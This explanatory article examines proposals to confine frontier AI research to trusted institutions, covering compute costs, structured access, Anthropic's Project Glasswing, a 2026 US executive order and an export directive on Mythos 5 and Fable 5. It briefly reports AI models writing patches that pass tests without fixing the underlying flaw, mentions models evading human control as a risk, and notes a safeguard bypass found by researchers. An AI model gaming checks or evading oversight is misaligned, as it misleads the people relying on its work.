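# Proposals to restrict frontier AI research to trusted institutions

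## What it means to restrict frontier AI research to trusted institutions

Proposals to restrict frontier AI research to trusted institutions would allow only certain organisations to build the most capable AI models, use them, or learn the details of how they work. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Frontier AI research means training such models, improving the methods for making them, and using them to get results that others cannot. A trusted institution is an organisation that a rule, a government or a developer allows to do or use what others may not. The label does not mean that the organisation deserves the trust, and much of the disagreement is about whether it does.

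*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on deliberate misuse of the technology, asked whether researchers could share some kinds of results only with people and organisations that met set criteria, such as good information security. The report left this as a question for further study and noted that research communities have good reasons to be open. By July 2026, the US government was doing something similar. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers.

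### How developers make a frontier model, and why few can

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating nodes with a vast number of connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In the next stage, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs, specialised chips that do many calculations at once. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on narrower material, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.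 They use fine-tuning, among other things, to make a model refuse harmful requests.

A model's weights hold everything it learned in training, and they are stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model, copy it, or fine-tune it again, and more fine-tuning can undo its training to refuse certain requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

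The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. They estimate that final runs took a 23% share at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. A competitor that learns what worked elsewhere might skip much of the exploratory research and build a similar model for far less money. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

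Even copying a leading system cheaply is expensive by ordinary standards, and the *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Chips and staff were the biggest expenses, and energy was a small one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, and SpaceXAI, in fifth place, about 600,000. These estimates have wide margins of error and include the chips that serve customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The leading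 laboratories rent much of their capacity, so the companies that own the chips matter too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

Skill is the other barrier, and it may be less durable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering and research. It reports that by May 2026 Claude, the company's own model, had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, while humans still mostly chose which problems to work on.

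Using a model costs far less than making one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) bases much of its case for regulation on this gap, since many more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than can afford to create one. Its clearest example is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to researchers on application in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its weights on several websites. Running a large model can still be expensive, though. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that one of Meta's later and much larger open-weight models needs at least eight H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Closed models also don't keep their lead for long. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model had matched the cyber capability of the best closed models from six to seven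 months earlier.

### Training, using, publishing

The simplest way to restrict model training is to require a licence for large training runs, usually defined by a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which the rule applies. A wider rule also covers research into better training methods, which is harder to police because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre. Testing those ideas does require a data centre, or at least many chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats this requirement as one of the main factors in whether governments could check compliance. The paper distinguishes controlled research, which is allowed under monitoring, from banned research. Under the kind of international agreement it considers, developers would have to stop research that advances frontier capabilities but could still serve their existing models.

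Restrictions can also target the use of a finished model, mainly through structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool, and that a developer can lend the tool while keeping the information. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through an interface. Use controls determine who may send requests, for what purpose, and which capabilities they can reach. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model or building their own version without those limits. The developer can also monitor use and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), following earlier work by Solaiman, lists several steps between a fully secret model and a fully open one: gradual release, hosted access, access through a programming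 interface, and downloadable weights. Rules about these steps do not cover internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model inside the company.

The remaining target is the publication of research findings. AI researchers have a strong habit of sharing their work openly, and Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, described how worries about misuse had begun to conflict with it. Shevlane doubts that selective publication is enough on its own. For example, Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot, DialoGPT, released the model without the last piece of code that makes it produce text. Users either couldn't generate text or found substitute code online and could use the model fully. No version of the release permitted only the good uses. Published information also cannot be taken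 back, and the people who receive it can pass it on. But secrecy makes laboratories harder to hold to account. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) observes that open research gives outsiders some view of the projects inside laboratories, which they need for that oversight.

The three targets overlap when a developer publishes a model's weights, because this immediately and permanently gives everyone the ability to use and alter the model.

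### Who the trusted institution might be

Most often, a company restricts access. A developer keeps its model on its own servers and chooses its customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020, when people had to apply for access. It can also give more people access as it chooses. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* on a programme that was to start with 10,000 academics in the summer of 2026.

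Other proposals would give the choice to a government agency. Anderljung and colleagues discuss a regulator that could license the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development, and the MAIAM proposal would have regulators run the tiers of access that developers now run themselves. A government may instead allow only organisations on an approved list to use a given model. Constantin described such an arrangement in July 2026.

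Several states could also act together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) sketches an allied project in which the United States and its partners, with private companies, would carry out the frontier training runs themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, would instead have a treaty body sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited categories, and require each member state to prevent prohibited research on its territory. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a public laboratory, the AI Safety Project, that would give leading researchers shared computing power and access to advanced models. One of its precedents is CERN, the European particle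 physics organisation.

Companies, allied projects and public laboratories would do the research, while agencies and treaty bodies would mostly decide who else may do it. Real arrangements combine these roles, so that a government approves a company's customers but the company still decides what those customers can ask its model to do. Someone who trusts only one of them has reason to examine the government's decisions and the company's separately.

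### Access, oversight and accountability

Three questions make such different schemes comparable.

Access covers who is admitted, who decides, and what people get once they are admitted. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish releasing a model from giving people access to it, which also depends on whether they have the hardware, whether they can work with the tools, and whether the model does what they need in their language. Being on an approved list may be of little use without these.

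Oversight concerns who checks the trusted institution, and with what powers. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, say that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Even access for inspection may depend on the laboratory's goodwill, which leaves an inspector in a weak position, however expert. In September 2026 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the two companies would not give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them.

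Accountability concerns who faces consequences, and who can appeal, when things go wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish it from answerability, which comes from a record of who decided what, so that somebody can be made to explain. Accountability begins only when the explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy, a change in the institution or a penalty. It matters both when a trusted institution causes harm and when the gatekeeper excludes somebody who should have access. In July 2026 a committee of the British parliament warned that UK scientists could lose access to foreign AI systems and other key technologies "at a whim", as Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported. A scientist in Leeds would have no obvious place to appeal a decision made in Washington.

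### The argument in premises

The proposals differ a great deal in design, but the case for them has a common skeleton:

1. Some frontier AI research is dangerous in the wrong hands, or when people do it carelessly.
2. Restriction would keep that research out of those hands.
3. The chosen institutions would be more careful than the people and organisations that the rule keeps out.
4. The losses from restriction are smaller than the harm it avoids.

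From these it follows that the research should stay with the chosen institutions. The argument needs all four.

Premise 1 covers two concerns, misuse and accidents. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a model that helps a non-expert make a biological weapon for the first, and a model that evades human control for the second. They add that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, during training or after release. They define frontier AI as only those highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, so danger is part of their definition. If frontier AI is instead defined by capability alone, premise 1 needs evidence.

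Premise 2 is about what a rule can achieve in practice, given theft, copying and developers in other countries. It also concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a released model adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge already allow. Premise 3 compares institutions, so it depends on facts about how the chosen ones behave. Premise 4 requires weighing the attacks and accidents that restriction prevents, which nobody can count directly, against the research that nobody did, the faults that outsiders did not find, and the power gained by whoever controls access. Anderljung and colleagues favour more restrictive handling of frontier models, but they also call the open release of AI models an important public good. They compare their position to the practice of security researchers who withhold news of a software flaw until the maker has had time to fix it.

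A proposal may depend on some premises more than others. A list of approved users mainly addresses the fear of misuse by outsiders. A treaty that bans certain research addresses the fear that nobody, including the leading laboratories, can do that research safely, so the treaty depends much less on premise 3.

### A university group

A university group might want to train its own large model, study dangerous abilities in an existing frontier model (such as how much it can help someone break into a computer network), and publish what it finds.

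A licence requirement for frontier training would forbid something most academic groups already cannot afford. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for renting more through the cloud. A training run that takes 10,000 chips one month would take four of the same chips more than two centuries. Renting more than a few thousand chips, even for a short time, can cost more than academics can pay, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The same paper cites a finding that the academic share of large models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Public computing helps somewhat. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The licence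 requirement would begin to restrict most academic groups if a public laboratory offered them the chips for frontier training.

The second plan depends on the developer's permission. An ordinary account may not be enough, because the developer has trained the model to refuse the requests the group needs to make. The group needs either the weights or a special arrangement with the developer. Shevlane suggests that academics could remotely test the inner workings of a private model without holding its weights. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) also discusses structured access for researchers, and asks how to include a wide range of institutions instead of those that already have the most resources. The company that controls access may also be the subject of the study. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that universities can have full academic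 freedom on paper but lack the means to investigate the most important systems, and it asks whether they can test companies' claims without depending on those companies.

If the group finds a reliable way to draw a dangerous ability out of the model, someone has to decide how much of the method to publish. A full account would help other researchers confirm the result and help the developer fix the problem, but it would also help an attacker. The decision could fall to the group itself, the developer under its terms of access, or a government agency. The group will want to know who can overrule the developer if it closes the group's account halfway through the work, or an agency if it holds up the paper for a year.

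## Early access for trusted partners: Project Glasswing and the US order of June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners who could use it from the start. Seven were large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom) and two were security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic made these choices itself, but two months later a US executive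 order gave the federal government a part in them.

### Anthropic's list and OpenAI's

Partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The work could include simulated attacks on their own networks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

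Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to get from ordinary user access to complete control. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people less committed to using them safely, so it wanted the owners of important software to find the flaws first. It also had no good way to release the model more widely. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) concedes that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like this. Such safeguards are hard to build because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests.

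That second announcement, on 2 June, added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that they included Samsung and NATO. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. This shared criterion measures how much a partner has to protect, while only the security requirements bear on whether its staff will handle the model carefully.

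OpenAI took a different approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies users' identities and then relaxes some of its models' restrictions for them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. That month OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version for vetted users. The programme has several levels, and OpenAI still restricts some dangerous requests even from verified defenders.

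A short list of large organisations is easy to supervise but leaves out a lone researcher who is good at finding flaws. Identity checks let that researcher in, but a verified person can still have bad intentions, so OpenAI also has to rely on monitoring. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026, and security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access.

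### Many flaws found, few recorded fixes

Early access is meant to let defenders repair software before attackers get similar tools, so the number of repairs matters more than the number of discoveries. Anthropic reports some of its findings to open-source projects and records them in a public ledger. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, has checked the ledger several times, most recently in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The breakdown below comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), which reported on that review.

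| Status on 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, including unchecked candidates | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those listed: duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Between early September and early November, the total grew by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

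The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of 37,966, but that percentage makes the project look worse than it is, because most of the 37,966 are candidates that nobody has checked. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the candidates at more than 29,000 and the number that staff had reviewed by hand at about 6,000. Of the 5,083 flaws that the ledger lists as either reported or fixed, about 4% are fixed. The ledger probably also lags, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's count of fixes. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, as Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Anthropic said in June that its partners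 had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but outsiders can't tell how many of those the partners have repaired.

Even 4% is low after seven months, and the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of people to check reports and repair flaws. In October, Anthropic responded with a scanner that lets open-source maintainers request reports and sort through them. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. This shifts work from Anthropic's staff to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of 34 of these, he rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to judge nine. The six confirmed flaws are 24% of the 25 reports he had judged, far below the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic counts as genuine, though curl is a single project and the company's figure may not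 cover reports that its staff never checked.

AI could in principle do the repairs too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave six serious, complicated flaws to an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, each under its developer's trusted-access programme. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not otherwise make the program behave worse. Both models rarely succeeded. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The models may well do better on simpler flaws, but the results are a reason to keep a skilled engineer involved, and the maintainers are short of skilled engineers.

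Time is limited. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In October Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 7 months, which is at the short end of that range. At the rate of fixes recorded in the autumn, maintainers would need nearly 50 years to clear the 4,866 flaws already reported to them. The real rate is surely higher than recorded, but clearing this backlog within a year would require about 50 times the recorded rate.

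VulnCheck also doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. This is weak evidence, since the number would also be low if the partners' head start had worked. The duplicates in the ledger are stronger evidence. VulnCheck had warned that the longer Anthropic's findings waited, the more likely it was that someone else would find and fix the same flaws, and duplicates now make up more than a fifth of the entries. Unless the others who found them were mostly Glasswing partners using the same model, people without Mythos were able to find many of these flaws. In that case, restricting the model would have prevented less harm than the launch announcement implied.

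### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the same day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The White House had abandoned the signing of an earlier version in May, as binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, recounts. The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

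1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of AI models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
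4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Government testers therefore get access first, then trusted partners, then the public. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partners' early access. It also doesn't define "trusted partners", as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI.

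All of this is formally voluntary. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) read it as encouraging early access without requiring it. A later clause says that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so an organisation that the government leaves off the list can't use the order to challenge the decision.

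Other parts of the order deal with the repair problem that Glasswing ran into. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, verify any that are found and decide which patches should come first. Other officials were to help small operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

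Ropes & Gray warned that the review windows, the partner tier and the clearinghouse "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". By mid-July something like this was happening. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was controlling who could use new models. It also reported that officials had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since a government can tell a developer which customers may have a model first without ruling on the release itself. Developers had also recently seen the government use compulsion, when it ordered Anthropic in June to suspend all access to its newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

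### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time and briefed a group of technology companies on 4 August. Axios then reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would see the details. Semafor had expected the framework to follow the government's existing evaluations. Cheaper open models would be exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption would spare small open developers a review, but a capable exempt model could then reach attackers and defenders on the same day.

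Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September for the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the arrangement. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal. The index lists the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft executive order, dated 24 May, which the government treats as its record on legal authority. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies that name partners cleared for early access.

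The earliest of those messages dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so the administration was clearing partners before it had finished the programme's rules. According to the index, the names came from the developers' confidential customer lists. Using those lists makes it less likely that officials favoured their friends, but it creates another bias, because an organisation that doesn't already buy from Anthropic, OpenAI or a similar company has no obvious way onto the list, however much good it could do with the model.

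### Who gets left out, and who can tell

A place on the list is commercially valuable because it gives a company access to a better model weeks before its competitors. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and reported confusion about the programme outside the administration. A company without a place can't tell whether it failed a test, no developer nominated it, or someone in the White House dislikes its chief executive.

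Protect Democracy takes the last possibility seriously. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration has used its regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment, and has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. The example of retaliation is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which itself has to agree its choice of partners with the government. Allen relies on past conduct and does not identify a partner that officials admitted as a favour or excluded as a punishment. But because the partners' names and the selection criteria are both secret, an outsider would be unlikely to find such a case even if there were several.

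The secrecy also causes harm even if no one intends it. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials had generally kept smaller and open-source AI companies out of their conversations about the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them and let them shape the rules in their own favour. The exemption for cheaper open models answers part of this complaint, but a small company with a closed model still has to decide whether to join a review it knows little about. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears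 that such companies would stay out.

Universities do badly under most of these arrangements. None of Glasswing's named launch partners is a university, and a research group with a few ordinary accounts is unlikely to stand out on a developer's customer list. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* also warns that the government may ask trusted partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. A bank can assign lawyers to handle such requests, but an academic group that wants to publish criticism of the model or the agency has more reason to refuse them. Anthropic's new tiers and OpenAI's identity checks are better suited to academics, provided that the government does not interfere with those programmes.

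Foreign access tended to narrow over 2026. In the spring OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers in the United States and Britain, and in June Anthropic was adding partners abroad. By August it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new models before the UK institute tested them, on the grounds that the developers are American companies. Limiting foreign access is hard to reconcile with the programme's purpose, because American companies depend on software that people in other countries maintain. A flaw in curl, for example, is a problem for an American bank until Stenberg, who is Swedish, or one of his colleagues fixes it.

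### The defence of staged release

Supporters of staged release can accept much of this and still prefer it to releasing the model to everyone at once. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as the maintainers of OpenBSD. Even if the list of partners is unfair, some defenders get a head start, and even a low rate of repair leaves fewer flaws open when similar models arrive. The argument is strongest for partners who patch their own products, but outsiders can't check those results.

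They can also say that the restriction is temporary. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and that it was working towards general access. In November it partly delivered on this by releasing Claude Fable 5.2 to the public. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must still apply for Mythos. A list that lasts for months does much less damage to competition and research than a permanent one. But the process starts again with each new model, so an organisation that is never put on the list could always be one model behind.

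In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, policy analysts worried about selection on political grounds but agreed that some sort of rule was better than nothing. One, from the libertarian Cato Institute, called the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction". There is a reasonable case for giving officials a say, because the NSA may know that an applicant has a compromised network, and a company choosing its own partners has a commercial reason to favour its best customers.

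The reply on secrecy is weaker. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is plausible for the benchmark, since adversaries could learn from a published test which abilities the NSA looks for. It is perhaps also plausible for the full list of partners, whom attackers might then target, although Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly named some of their partners without evident harm. It is harder to believe of the eligibility criteria. The 28 organisations accept that the government may withhold some portions, and ask for the standards, requirements and structure.

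Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually be best suited to do this work. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from the organisations it turned down, neither of which the June order requires the government to do.

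## A government list of approved users: the June 2026 directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after it expanded Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but it passed risky cybersecurity questions to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals without a licence, and the company switched both off for every customer.

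The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time Anthropic had to comply at about 90 minutes. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the rule applied "until further notice" and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal and civil penalties.

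### The stated concern

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. His letter gave no evidence for this. Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and that their report had reached the government. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

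Anthropic disputed that Amazon's report showed anything dangerous. It tested several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, and found that they could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. If that is right, the marginal risk from this bypass was close to zero, and the order kept nothing from Chinese military intelligence that it couldn't already get at home. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its test covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. A government could reasonably worry that someone who had found a narrow bypass would go on to find a broad one. Anthropic answered that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours looking for a broad bypass without finding one.

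Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before Congress. According to S&P Global, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for Kessler, although even the strongest safeguards yet may not be enough for a model like this.

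### How using a chatbot can count as an export

The US Export Administration Regulations cover both goods and technology, meaning technical information such as the design of a chip. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer reads a controlled blueprint in Texas, the law treats the blueprint as exported to India. This makes sense for information, because she can take what she has learned home.

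The rule applies less clearly to a model that people use over the internet, because they never receive the weights. Commerce therefore had to treat using the model as equivalent to receiving the technology. Tech Policy Press describes this as an analogy between access to an AI capability and access to controlled technical knowledge, and notes that lawyers disagree about whether existing law supports it.

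Some of them thought the letter didn't do what it was meant to do. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, wrote that it was so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as Gizmodo reported. In his view, using a model through a digital interface isn't an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether each answer could instead be treated as a release of technology to the user. But the letter restricted the models themselves and didn't mention individual answers, and the bureau had previously said that merely potential access to information is not a release. The essay suggests that Commerce could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead. Lawfare, by contrast, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

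Commerce issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. According to HEAL Security, Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on another to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

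Just Security says that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that those letters concerned specific buyers. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign national, or roughly 96% of humanity. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

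### Why Americans lost access too

The directive allowed US citizens in the United States to keep using Fable 5, but Anthropic turned it off for them too because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. A billing address shows where a customer lives but not their citizenship. Business customers are harder to check because their software may send requests from hundreds of employees through one account. Greenberg Traurig warned these customers that they might have to trace indirect use too, including use by contractors and by automated tools that call the model without anyone logging in. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and faced criminal penalties for mistakes, so a complete shutdown was the only safe choice.

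OpenAI was already verifying the identities of people who wanted its cyber tools, so a developer given a few weeks' notice could probably have kept verified Americans connected. Instead, the order took the model away from people it was meant to protect. Gizmodo described an open letter objecting that American security professionals could no longer use the models for defence.

The directive named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said that access to its other models would continue. TNW's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some American security teams kept their access to Mythos, while a European agency, the first in Europe to get it, was the first to lose it. Anthropic did not explain how it chose who kept access. TNW objected that a private company was deciding who could keep a tool that mattered for national security.

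### Annex A

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, this time allowing "certain trusted partners", listed in an attachment called Annex A, to have Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list contained more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. A source told Reuters, whose story Hiru News carried, that the list included many Fortune 500 companies and that many of the approved companies came from Project Glasswing. So the government seems to have started from Anthropic's own list and removed everyone abroad. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June.

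*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that it was unclear which companies the government would choose. Anthropic described these companies as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". None of these reports names a university or an academic laboratory. A university department would have trouble meeting Anthropic's description, although one of the listed agencies could have its own research laboratory.

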